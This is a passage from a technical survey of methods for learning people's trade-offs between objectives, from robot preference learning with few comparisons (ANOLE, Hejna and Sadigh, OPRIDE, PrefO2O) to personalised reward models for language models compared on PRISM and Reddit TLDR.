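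In the fruit game, the hidden weights put everything on a single nutrient. After 15 episodes, the agent had put its largest weight on the right nutrient in all six tests, with values between 0.75 and 0.96. In Super Mario the agent had 100 episodes for each test, and the results were mixed:

| The only objective that counted | Inferred weight on it | Largest inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.53 | Moving forward, 0.53 |
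| Saving time | 0.22 | Staying alive, 0.25 |
| Staying alive | 0.35 | Staying alive, 0.35 |
| Collecting coins | 0.70 | Collecting coins, 0.70 |
| Eliminating enemies | 0.23 | Collecting coins, 0.39 |

Yang and colleagues describe these weights as well aligned with the true ones. That description fits the fruit game, but in two of the five Mario games the largest weight fell on the wrong objective. In the game about saving time, all five weights were between 0.14 and 0.25, so the agent had learned very little about which objectives mattered. One possible reason is that the objectives in Mario overlap. A player who survives longer also gets more chances to collect coins and eliminate enemies, so quite different weights can lead to similar play and scores.

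The agent also played for the game's ordinary score, and the search gave a weight of 0.37 to moving forward and 0.23 to saving time. Yang and colleagues note that this fits how people often play, running for the flag as fast as possible. Nobody knows which weights the ordinary score corresponds to, so these weights can't be checked against a correct answer.

All 11 hidden preferences in the two games concerned only one objective, and such preferences are probably the easiest to find. A delivery operator who cares only about speed gets the best run from any input above 0.6, so an estimate of 0.65 is as useful as one of 0.95. But an operator with a weight of 0.58 gets the best run only from inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. None of the hidden preferences was a mixture, such as 0.6 on coins and 0.4 on staying alive, although most real trade-offs are mixtures.

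### Weights that drift

Priorities can also shift while the agent is working, for example when a battery runs low. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case called dynamic preference inference. The agent receives no weights. In the two main experiments, a network takes the last three situations as input and outputs a probability distribution over the weights. The agent draws eight candidate sets of weights from this distribution, estimates the weighted total that each would bring, and acts on the one with the highest estimate. It repeats this at every step.

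In the first experiment, the agent queues for food and can wait or cut in. Cutting in is unfair to others, but the agent may run out of energy if it waits too long. The second experiment is a maze with a deadline, hazards and limited energy. Both include sudden events. In the maze, the remaining time can shrink by 30%, new hazards can appear, and the energy cost of each step can double. Cao and colleagues measured the average return (total reward per episode) and how often the agent got the food or reached the goal. They used ten training runs with 200 test episodes each.

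| Agent | Queue: return | Queue: success | Maze: return | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −24.2 | 17% | −223.6 | 0% |
| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10% | 16.2 | 1% |
| Weights set by a rule for each event | −3.5 | 25% | 10.4 | 0% |
| Inferred weights | 10.3 | 40% | 30.2 | 59% |
| Ordinary training on the return | 15.0 | 1% | 85.6 | 0% |
| Ordinary training on success | −5.6 | 47% | −15.3 | 61% |
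| Told of events, with hand-written rules | 14.4 | 49% | 40.3 | 63% |

Inferring the weights clearly worked better than using fixed weights or simple rules, but those were weak baselines. In the queue, an agent with fixed weights succeeded less often than one that acted at random. An agent can also score well on either measure without changing its weights. The two agents with ordinary training each beat dynamic preference inference on the measure they had trained for, and in the maze the one trained on the return earned almost three times as much. But each did badly on the other measure, while the agent that inferred its weights did reasonably well on both. In a third experiment, with a simulated cheetah, the agent that inferred its weights succeeded in 81% of episodes, compared with 53% for an agent with rule-based weights and almost 100% for one that knew about the events and had hand-written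 rules for them.

Cao and colleagues compute the return with a single fixed set of weights, so these experiments don't model a person whose priorities drift. Only the circumstances change, and the agent infers weights to cope with them. There are no true weights to check the inferred ones against. Cao and colleagues show that the inferred weights point in a similar direction to the rewards the agent is receiving, which they take as a sign that the weights are meaningful. But this similarity is weak evidence, because training already pushes the weights to line up with the agent's returns.

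The way the agent learns its weights would also be a problem if it served a real operator. The main part of the training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, G_i\Big] - \mathrm{KL}$$

where $G_i$ is the return the agent expects on objective $i$, and the KL term is a penalty for moving far from a neutral distribution in which no objective stands out. The sum grows when weight moves to objectives that are going well. In the maze, stepping on a hazard earns a negative reward, so when hazards multiply, the expected return on avoiding them falls. The agent can then raise the sum by giving hazards less weight. Taken alone, this part of the training teaches the agent to care less about a danger as the danger grows.

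Cao and colleagues intend something like this, because they want the agent to stop giving weight to goals it can't currently reach. That may be sensible for a deadline that has become impossible to meet, but a delivery robot shouldn't give pedestrians less weight because the street is crowded. In the maze episodes they describe, the agent steers around new hazards, but it can see them, so it may avoid them without giving them a large weight.

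### Mixing separate planners

Trial and error with new weights is risky for a real robot, so some methods learn only from recorded runs. *TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate planner for each objective and combines the planners when the robot acts. Each planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and removes noise in small steps until a plausible sequence of future states remains. At every step, each planner computes a correction, and TORA applies the weighted sum of the corrections. Another model then predicts which actions lead from one state to the next.

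The reason this can work is a short calculation. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)$ be the probability of a plan $\tau$ in the recorded data and $R_i(\tau)$ its total reward on objective $i$. If a planner maximises reward on objective $i$ and pays a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the data, its best distribution over plans satisfies

$$\log p_i(\tau) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(\tau) + \frac{R_i(\tau)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

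Multiplying each of these equations by $w_i$ and adding them up gives

$$\sum_i w_i \log p_i(\tau) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(\tau) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(\tau) + \text{constant}$$

because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is the best distribution for the weighted sum of all the rewards. A diffusion model works with the gradient of the log-probability, so mixing the gradients gives the gradient for the mixture. This is exact for finished plans. TORA also mixes the corrections for plans that still contain noise, and there the result is only approximate.

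Adding an objective requires one new planner and no change to the others. Each planner learns from pairs of recorded runs to favour the one that does better on its objective. The program decides which run is better from measured rewards, such as speed, without human judgements.

Li and colleagues tested TORA with 501 pairs of weights on four simulated robots. Among methods that were not given weights in training, it had the largest hypervolume on three robots and came within 1% of the best on the fourth. It did about as well as MODULI, a diffusion planner that is given weights in training, except that its hypervolume was slightly smaller on the ant robot.

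A second set of tests required the robot to keep a safety cost below a limit. TORA did so in all six tasks, but sometimes its reward was low. On one drone task it earned 0.16, while a competing method earned 0.60 and also stayed within the limit. The weights did not guarantee safety. Li and colleagues tried a range of weights in the simulator and, for each task, kept the pair with the highest reward among those that met the limit. A real robot could exceed the limit during such a search. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* (2026) treats this as a general problem and separates objectives that an agent may trade against one another from constraints that should not be negotiable.

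Li and colleagues keep weights out of the training data partly because, they argue, it is often unrealistic to expect exact numerical trade-offs from users. TORA still needs those numbers when it runs. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that choosing good weights at deployment is also difficult because it takes a lot of prior knowledge, which people usually acquire by watching many good demonstrations. Its method therefore doesn't use handcrafted weights for the new task.

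### Language models with adjustable weights

Language models can also take as input the weights on objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models supply the score for each objective. *One Model for All* (2026) trains a single language model this way, and can fine-tune a model with seven billion parameters on one A6000 graphics card.

*One Model, Many Goals* (2026) adds meta-learning and, like Meta-MORL, treats each set of weights as a task. Its inner loop trains a copy of the model for one set of weights at a time, and its outer loop combines the adapted copies into an update of the shared parameters. This is meant to keep training for one trade-off from interfering with training for another, because such interference can make a model insensitive to the weights it receives. The model's parameters stay fixed during use, so a new trade-off requires only new input. According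 to the paper, the method covers the Pareto front more densely and does better on weights that were absent from training.

*One Model, Many Goals* also replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed form of the Chebyshev function. The basic function measures how far a behaviour falls short of the ideal on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and returns the largest result. The behaviour with the smallest value is chosen. Take the three behaviours from the start of the report, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights. The largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for each of the first two and 0.3 for the third, so the function selects the balanced behaviour, which no weighted sum could do. The smoothing makes the function easier to train with.

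*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses meta-learning to train a small network that reads each prompt and produces weights for it. A second network turns the weights into an adjustment to the language model's internal state just before the model picks the next word. The language model writes responses, reward models score them, and the program keeps the best 70%. The inner loop trains the second network to make these responses more likely. The outer loop trains the first network to make the same responses more likely while keeping the weights it produces close to reference values, which come from the reward scores.

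The weights depend on the prompt, so two users who typed the same prompt during training would get the same weights. In the tests, Xu and colleagues set the weights themselves and varied them across 2,000 prompts for each of two tasks. For open-ended conversation, their method gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, and of helpfulness and humour, than the methods they compared it with. For summaries of Reddit posts, it did about as well on one pair of objectives as Reward Soups, which trains one model per objective and blends the models' parameters.

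In one check, Xu and colleagues replaced the weight-producing network with the reference values alone, which give the most weight to the objective on which a response scored highest. The results were worse than with random weights. A response's high score for harmlessness, for example, is apparently a poor guide to how much harmlessness should count. Reward models also use different scales, so a high score on one may mean less than a lower score on another.

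Xu and colleagues also print some of the responses. Asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful, the model with all its weight on helpfulness answered yes and mentioned a study that it did not name. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied in one sentence that the claim is an exaggeration. With equal weights, it said that it lacked the evidence to confirm the claim and that people in all walks of life can be unfaithful. A user could easily pick the best of these answers but would be unlikely to think of asking for weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The testers chose the weights themselves, so the experiment does not show whether the model could have found the right weights from a few of a user's choices between answers.

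## Experiments where a teacher compares pieces of behaviour

In 2022, two research groups built agents that had to learn a new task only from a teacher's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours, without being given weights or scores for the task. In most tests the teacher was a program that had access to the true reward and could answer thousands of questions. Both groups also tried their methods with human teachers.

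### Ten questions, some of them answered wrongly

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, allowed their agent ten questions per task. They call the method ANOLE, for "adaptation with noisy oracle", where the oracle is the teacher. Meta-training runs in a simulator that supplies the true rewards of many earlier tasks. It produces three things:

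- A task vector for each earlier task, which is a list of five numbers that stands for what the task rewards. Training finds the numbers, and nobody gives them names.
- A policy that takes a task vector as input and behaves accordingly.
- A predictor of the teacher's answers. Given two pieces of behaviour and a task vector, it uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict which piece a teacher with that task in mind would prefer.

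On a new task, all of these stay fixed. The program draws some candidate vectors from the range that the earlier tasks covered, and the teacher's answers only have to show which candidate fits best. One round has three steps:

1. The program takes 100 random pairs from its recordings and predicts how each candidate would judge each pair.
2. It shows the teacher the pair that will reduce the uncertainty most in the worst case, that is, after the less helpful of the two possible answers.
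3. Every candidate that predicted the other answer gets a mark against it.

After ten rounds, the agent acts on the candidate with the fewest marks. A wrong answer adds one mark to the true candidate but doesn't eliminate it, whereas in the delivery robot's simple search, a single wrong answer permanently ruled out the operator's true weight.

Ren and colleagues took their measure of uncertainty from the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player thinks of an item and the other asks yes-or-no questions, knowing that some of the answers may be false. Elwyn Berlekamp worked out in 1968 how to keep score in such a game. Suppose there are $K$ questions in all, the teacher has answered $k$ of them, and at most $E$ answers can be wrong. A candidate with $e$ marks against it then counts

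$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

This is the number of ways the teacher's remaining errors could occur if that candidate were the true one. A candidate with more than $E$ marks has a count of zero. Berlekamp's volume is the sum of these counts over all candidates.

If a teacher answers ten questions with at most two errors, each candidate fits 56 possible sequences of answers, because there is one way to make no error, ten ways to make one and 45 ways to make two. There are 1,024 possible sequences in total. The right candidate can be identified with certainty only if no sequence fits two candidates, which limits the number of candidates to 1,024/56, or about 18.3. Ten questions can therefore separate at most 18 candidates, which is the number ANOLE uses.

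The volume starts at 18 × 56 = 1,008. After the first answer, each candidate that predicted it correctly contributes 1 + 9 + 36 = 46, and each candidate that did not contributes 1 + 9 = 10. If nine candidates predicted each answer, the volume falls to 504 whichever answer the teacher gives. If the split was 15 to 3, the volume falls to 720 when the teacher gives the answer the fifteen predicted and to 288 otherwise. ANOLE compares pairs by the larger of the two possible remaining volumes, so it prefers the even split. Halving the volume almost exactly ten times would reduce it from 1,008 to 1, leaving a single candidate. A sample of 100 random pairs may not contain a question that splits the volume so evenly, so 18 is an upper limit on the number of candidates.

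The number also assumes that the teacher never makes more than two errors. A teacher who gets each answer wrong with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, makes two errors in ten on average, but has a 32% chance of making three or more. Ten such answers carry only about 2.8 bits of information, while telling 18 candidates apart takes 4.2. The assumption makes up the difference by ruling out every combination of answers with three or more errors. Ren and colleagues chose questions under this assumption but tested with independent errors, which they consider more realistic. Even with ideal questions, ANOLE could therefore be guaranteed to find the right candidate in only 68% of sessions, though in the others it might still find it or choose a similar one.

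### How ANOLE performed

The tests used six tasks with simulated walking robots. Depending on the task, the robot had to discover whether to go forwards or backwards, how fast to run, which way to head or which spot to reach. A program compared the true rewards of each pair of runs and reversed its answer 20% of the time.

ANOLE clearly beat two variants that kept the same set-up but chose questions more simply. One used a greedy search, which ignores a candidate after its first mismatch when picking the next question, and the other asked about random pairs. The random variant still beat PEARL, an earlier meta-learning method that Ren and colleagues had modified so that a neural network converted the answers directly into a task vector. Much of ANOLE's gain over PEARL therefore came from checking a list of candidates against the answers, which the random variant also did.

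When the simulated teacher made no errors, the greedy search did as well as ANOLE. ANOLE's lead grew as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, but it almost disappeared when the errors followed the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model the teacher errs mainly on close calls. Most of the pairs differed clearly, so the teacher rarely erred, and even random questions worked about as well. Berlekamp's volume therefore helps when the teacher can err on any question, but adds little when nearly all the answers are correct.

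Ren and colleagues ran three of the tasks with human answers, in 20 sessions per task with ten questions each. The screen showed each run only as a path on a flat map, with an arrow for the goal. Participants judged by this assigned goal rather than by their own preferences. Their answers contradicted the goal 6.2% of the time, and the robots scored higher than with the 20% error rate. If human errors were independent, a 6.2% rate would produce three or more errors in only about 2% of sessions, so the assumption of at most two errors fits the participants much better than it does the simulated teacher.

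The human test was easy, though. Two of the three tasks had only two possible goals, forwards and backwards, so one correct answer could have identified the goal. Only the third, in which a four-legged robot could head in any direction, needed several answers. The human results also cover only ANOLE, not the greedy or random search, so they don't show that its way of choosing questions helped people.

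### A reward model that starts over after each batch of answers

ANOLE's new tasks had to resemble its earlier ones closely, because the teacher's answers could only select among vectors from the same range. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, wanted a robot arm to learn to close a window after practice with other objects. They applied MAML to a reward model, so the teacher's answers change its parameters and can in principle teach it a reward unlike any it learned before.

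Most of their tests used Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Meta-training covered ten tasks, each with 25 variations in object positions. For each variation, a program generated 6,000 comparisons by adding up the true rewards of short runs, for a total of 1.5 million comparisons.

On the new task, the reward model and the robot learn together:

1. The robot practises by trial and error, using the current reward model for its rewards.
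2. Every 5,000 steps, the program shows the teacher a batch of 8 to 20 pairs. After the first batch, it selects pairs on which three copies of the reward model disagree most.
3. The program resets the reward model to its meta-learned starting point and refits it to all the answers received so far.
4. It recalculates the rewards of past experience with the refitted model, and practice continues.

The reset matters because MAML prepares only that starting point for quick adaptation, and a model that continued from its last fit would move away from it with every batch. Hejna and Sadigh tested a version without the reset, which did worse than the full method but generally better than learning without earlier tasks.

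Their main comparison was with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns each task from scratch. They gave both methods one-twentieth of PEBBLE's original number of comparisons, which was 200 for Window Close and Door Close, 500 for Door Unlock and Button Press, 1,000 for Drawer Open and 2,500 for Sweep Into, in which the arm pushes an object into a hole. With the meta-learned reward model, the robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the tasks. On every task except Button Press, it eventually did as well as a robot trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful. Halving the number of comparisons made little difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into.

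The twentyfold reduction applies only to comparisons for the new tasks. Over the six tasks, the method used 4,900 comparisons instead of 98,000, or about 15,500 fewer per task. If people had supplied the 1.5 million earlier comparisons, the robot would have had to learn nearly 100 new tasks before the method reduced the total number of comparisons. The method saves human effort when a simulator can label the earlier tasks or when somebody has already collected those comparisons.

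Hejna and Sadigh also trained a simulated cheetah to run at 1.5 metres per second after training it at ten other speeds. About 100 comparisons were enough, whereas PEBBLE performed much worse even with 1,000.

### Sessions with people

In the first human sessions, one person who knew both the method and the tasks answered every question. The budgets were 36 comparisons for moving a point to a target, 48 for moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), 64 for Window Close and 100 for Door Close. This person trained four policies at once, two with each method. Training all four on Door Close took about an hour, or nine seconds per answer including the waits for training.

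Selecting pairs by disagreement suited human teachers poorly, because many of the pairs rated most informative looked identical to a person. They differed only slightly in the positions of the robot's joints. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions, though each skip still counted towards the budget. On the two Meta-World tasks, they also drew the first half of the pairs at random. They gave up some theoretical information to get questions that a person could answer. The loss may have been small, since in their simulated tests selecting by disagreement helped on Drawer Open but made no difference on some other tasks.

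The meta-learned reward model did better than PEBBLE on both target-reaching tasks and on Window Close, which PEBBLE could not solve. On the Meta-World tasks, it also made the questions easier for the teacher to answer. The model already rewarded contact with objects, so the robot soon produced runs that looked different from one another. One late question about the window showed a closed window next to an open one, while PEBBLE's question at the same stage showed two similar arm positions.

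PEBBLE made real progress on Door Close. Hejna and Sadigh suspect that the prior hindered their own method. The earlier tasks rewarded grasping an object before moving it, but a robot can shut a door by slamming its arm into it. They give this as an example of meta-training that keeps a reward model too close to past tasks, and they expect learning from scratch to work better on a task very unlike the earlier ones. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since it comes from two training runs per method and a single teacher.

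Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the Reacher task with 48 comparisons per policy. The meta-learned model beat PEBBLE for all four users. It performed well when at least 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward, and worse when fewer did. The 75% threshold is approximate because it is based on only four users, with one policy each.

### Distances on a real arm

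The final test used a real Franka Panda arm. A program supplied the comparisons in simulation, 200 for reaching a target and up to 2,000 for pushing a block. Hejna and Sadigh then transferred the policies to the robot. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of a run.

| Task | Meta-learned reward model | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
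| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

Meta-learning brought the arm or block closer to the goal in all four cases, but none of the averages meets Hejna and Sadigh's standard for success. The results for the first pushing goal varied so much (±17.5 cm) that the advantage there is uncertain. The test shows that a policy learned from comparisons can transfer to a real robot, but because no person took part, it doesn't show that people could have taught the policy.

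### What people can and cannot tell apart

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) later measured directly how often people fail to see a difference. Five people judged 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. For each pair, they chose the gait whose body height and tilt were closer to those in a reference video, or answered that they couldn't decide. An answer took about seven seconds. In about 60% of judgements of the most similar pairs, participants couldn't decide. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough.

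In *CLARIFY* (2025), people taught a simulated figure to walk, giving 100 answers in each of three training runs. The program learns a map that places two behaviours close together if the teacher skipped the pair and further apart if the teacher could choose between them. It then favours pairs whose distance on the map is typical of those the teacher could choose between. The table compares these pairs with pairs selected only because reward models disagreed about them.

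| What people judged | Pairs without a choice | Choices that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with an arrow for the goal (Ren and colleagues) | not reported | 6% |
| Very similar gaits (Kadokawa and colleagues) | about 60% | under 20% |
| Very different gaits (Kadokawa and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| Walking, pairs selected for clarity (*CLARIFY*) | 37% | 13% |
| Walking, pairs selected by disagreement (*CLARIFY*) | 47% | 33% |

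A person shown 100 pairs selected for clarity would give about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. With 100 pairs selected by disagreement, the same person would give 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the first set provides more than six times as much information. The figures trained on pairs selected for clarity also walked better, with an average return of 421 against 266.

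Some of the answers counted as errors in these rates may be correct under a different trade-off. Kadokawa and colleagues told participants to consider both height and tilt but let them decide which was more important. To mark the answers, they divided each deviation by the full range of that feature and added the two with equal weights. Suppose one gait is level but 8 cm too high, and another has the right height but tilts by 8 degrees. The deviations are 0.2 and 0.4 of their ranges, so the first gait is the correct answer under equal weights. A participant who gave height more than twice the weight of tilt would prefer the second and be marked wrong.

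### Fewer questions since 2025

Meta-learning is one of several ways researchers have since reduced the number of comparisons. *Preference VLM* (2025) gets some of the labels from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. This halved the number of human comparisons needed to match PEBBLE on five Meta-World tasks.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses only ten comparisons per task and no earlier tasks. The program starts from a store of recorded runs and trains several reward models. For each model, it also estimates how much reward would follow from each situation. It then asks the teacher to compare the two runs whose estimated difference in value varies most between the models. This directs the questions towards finding the best behaviour rather than measuring the rewards of poor behaviour precisely. The program also discounts future rewards more heavily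 where the estimates disagree, so that the robot doesn't pursue a reward that exists only in a faulty model.

On ten Meta-World tasks, OPRIDE reached an average score of 65, compared with 57 for the best alternative and about 30 for selecting by disagreement. But a good part of this performance comes from the stored runs. When Yang, Hu and colleagues gave the same learning algorithm a reward of zero everywhere, it still scored 58 on one pushing task, against 59 with the ten answers. On a sweeping task, though, the answers raised the score from 29 to 79. A robot that begins with recordings of good behaviour only has to recognise it, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's robot also had to discover it.

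*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no comparisons on the new task. People first answer 100 questions on each of one to three earlier tasks. For a new pair of runs, the program finds earlier pairs that differ in a similar way and copies the answers people gave there. A copied answer counts for less if the matching pairs received conflicting answers or if the new pair looks unlike anything from the earlier tasks. In simulation, the method did as well as learning from correct answers on the new task, and sometimes better, partly because its reward model had a head start. On a real Kinova arm, it stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for an earlier method that matches raw movements.

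The same study contains the most important retest of Hejna and Sadigh's method. Wang and colleagues trained it on the small number of earlier answers that their own method received, usually 300 over three tasks, and then gave it 100 human answers on the new task. It performed poorly throughout. Wang and colleagues say that the original assumed roughly 10,000 earlier comparisons, but Hejna and Sadigh report 1.5 million, so the retest cut the earlier data about 5,000-fold. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the method as Hejna and Sadigh ran it, but it does show that a MAML reward model needs many earlier comparisons, which in practice have to come from a simulator with known rewards.

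| Method | Earlier information | Comparisons on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| ANOLE (Ren and colleagues) | True rewards of earlier tasks | 10 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | 1.5 million computed comparisons (Meta-World) | 200–2,500 from a program, 36–100 from people |
| *CLARIFY* | Recorded runs | 100–2,000 from a program, 100 from people |
| OPRIDE (Yang, Hu and colleagues) | Recorded runs | 10 |
| PrefO2O (Wang and colleagues) | 100 human answers per earlier task | 0 |

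More comparisons don't always help. In *CLARIFY*, success on a dial-turning task rose from 60% with 100 comparisons to 77% with 500, then stayed there up to 2,000. *PAWS* (2026) reports that an older method, DPPO, succeeded in an average of 13% of attempts across ten Meta-World tasks with 50 comparisons, and 14% with 500.

### From goals to trade-offs

Both of the 2022 studies, and most of their successors, change what the robot has to do by giving it a new direction, speed, target or object. An operator's trade-off concerns how the robot should do a task when its objectives conflict, and the experiments mostly hold that constant. In Hejna and Sadigh's block-pushing experiment, for example, the reward was a weighted sum of two penalties, with a weight of 0.1 on the squared distance between arm and block and 1 on the squared distance between block and goal. Only the position of the goal changed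 across the earlier tasks and the test. The cheetah's reward likewise combined a penalty for the wrong speed with a penalty for effort, in a fixed balance.

ANOLE would need little change to handle trade-offs. Its candidates could be sets of weights, and the program would count their mismatches in the same way. Eighteen candidates would cover a single weight well, because if they were spread evenly from 0 to 1 they would be about 0.06 apart, and at least one would fall in the range from 0.5 to 0.6 where the delivery robot's run D is best. With five objectives, 18 candidates would allow only about two values for each of the four free weights. ANOLE would then depend on earlier operators having had weights similar to the new operator's.

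The numbers of questions are harder to transfer, and they could rise or fall. Hejna and Sadigh used many of their questions to teach the robot what a new task was about. A robot that already has good measures of speed and energy only has to learn the weights, so fewer answers might be enough. But questions about a fine difference in weights compare nearly equal runs, which are harder to judge than whether a robot runs forwards or backwards, and people would probably get far more than 6% of them wrong. Those mistakes would also be harder to identify. An experimenter who assigns the goal can check each answer against it, but when operators judge by their own priorities, the experimenter cannot tell a mistake from an unusual preference without asking again or seeing whether they are happy with the result.

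PrefO2O copies answers from earlier people and takes none from a new operator, so it cannot adapt to that operator's own trade-off, such as putting smoothness first. Wang and colleagues found that the learned preferences followed progress towards the object most closely, then the directness of the path, and smoothness least. That ranking resembles a trade-off averaged over the earlier teachers.

*FLoRA* (2025) addresses a closer problem, in which a robot keeps its task but has to adopt a new style. Researchers usually collect a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons for such a change. Ordinary retraining on so few can erase what the reward model learned about the original task, so a delivery robot trained to drive gently might stop making deliveries. FLoRA preserves the task by leaving the original parameters unchanged and learning a small correction to them. Its datasets are still at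 least ten times larger than ANOLE's ten questions.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the objectives. People name their own objectives, such as speed, safety or careful placement, and compare two runs on each one separately. A reward model learns to score a run on any named objective, and the robot's policy uses these scores together. On four real and two simulated tasks, this improved results by 38 percentage points over methods that learn from success alone or from a single overall comparison. A person can say that one run is faster and the other safer, a conflict that an overall comparison would hide. These separate answers teach the robot what speed and safety look like, but they don't by themselves determine how much speed a particular operator would give up for safety. Learning that still requires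 the operator to choose between runs that are better on different objectives.

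## Language models tested on the recorded choices of real people

Teaching a robot through comparisons requires people to watch recordings, and most of the robot studies had only a handful of participants. For language models, researchers can use stored conversations in which thousands of people indicated which of two or more responses they preferred. The researchers fit a reward model to some of one person's choices and count how many of that person's other choices it predicts.

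### Meta Reward Modeling step by step

Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, adapts only a person's weights on the shared base reward functions. An existing general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward, first turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content. Two base functions then turn the embedding into two scores.

Meta-training runs MAML's two loops on batches of two earlier users. The inner loop takes one gradient step from the shared starting weights, using 10% of each user's comparisons. The outer loop tests the adapted weights on the other 90%, and the user with the higher loss has more influence on the update. For a new user, only the inner loop runs, using all the available comparisons.

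Suppose the starting weights are 0.5 and 0.5. A new user prefers a short answer that the first base function puts 2 points below the alternative and the second puts 1 point above it. The weighted sum puts the short answer half a point behind, so the predicted probability $P$ of this choice was only 38%. The gradient step is

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \alpha\,(1-P)\,\big(\phi_k(\text{chosen}) - \phi_k(\text{rejected})\big)$$

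With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, the weights move to about 0.38 and 0.56, and the probability rises to 45%. Three such choices would together move the weights to 0.13 and 0.69 in a single step, and the model would then favour the short answer, with a probability of 61%.

Cai and colleagues used much smaller steps in their experiments, setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 on one dataset and 0.005 on the other. They used the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each number by about $\alpha$ however strong the evidence is. A step that small can reverse a ranking only if the two responses are nearly tied or the base functions give them large, opposing scores. Meta-training can produce such base functions, since it favours whatever makes one small step useful.

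To help people who are hard to fit, the outer loop multiplies each user's held-out loss $L_i$ by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L_i-\tau)/\gamma}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. If a batch has two users with losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the threshold is 0.7 and the factors are 0.40 and 0.60. In a batch of two, the user with the higher loss counts as hard to fit. Batches of eight raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users but lowered average accuracy. Concentrating on the hardest 10% of each batch also lowered average accuracy and did not help the hardest users.

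### Four rival methods

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of mixture without a meta-learned start. Training fits the base functions and all the earlier users' weights together. For a new user, the program keeps the base functions fixed and searches for the non-negative weights, summing to one, that best explain the few available choices. But training doesn't include fitting weights to only a few choices, so it doesn't prepare the base functions for a user whose weights depend on three or four answers.

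*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents variational preference learning (VPL), which describes each person by an inferred vector. One network takes a few of a person's comparisons as input and outputs a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model then takes a vector and a response as input. Neither network changes for a new person. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a fixed prior, and the distribution's spread indicates the uncertainty about the person. On language tasks where users had conflicting preferences, VPL did 10–25% better than earlier methods.

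In *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO), Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) train a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict a group's next choice from a few earlier ones. This is also meta-learning, with each group as a practice task. They tested it on the opinions of demographic groups in the United States, whole countries and individual users.

In *PAL* (2024), each person is a point in the same space as the responses, and the response closer to that point wins. The person's point is a mixture of shared prototype points $p_k$. This sounds unlike a weighted sum, but because the weights sum to one,

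$$\Big\|x-\sum_k w_k\,p_k\Big\|^2 = \sum_k w_k\,\|x-p_k\|^2 - c$$

where $c$ is the same for every response $x$. Ranking responses by their squared distance from the mixed point therefore gives the same order as a weighted sum of their squared distances from the prototypes. (PAL first passes the points through a neural network, so the equality is exact only if that network is linear.)

### Results on PRISM and Reddit TLDR

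Cai and colleagues compared all these methods on two datasets. In PRISM, participants talked with language models and scored the responses. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The tests used 1,287 participants with about six dialogues each. Reddit TLDR contains posts, each with two summaries and an annotator's choice between them. Only 40 annotators had made enough choices to be included, but they averaged about 3,750 each.

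Half of the people served as earlier users and half as new ones, and half of each person's choices were used only for testing. A new PRISM user therefore supplied about three dialogues. On Reddit TLDR, each new user supplied 50 pairs and each earlier user supplied 100 or 150. The table gives the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random divisions of the users.

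| Reward model | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs per earlier user | Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs per earlier user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward without further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One model for everybody | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| GPO | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, first embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
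| Meta Reward Modeling, second embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

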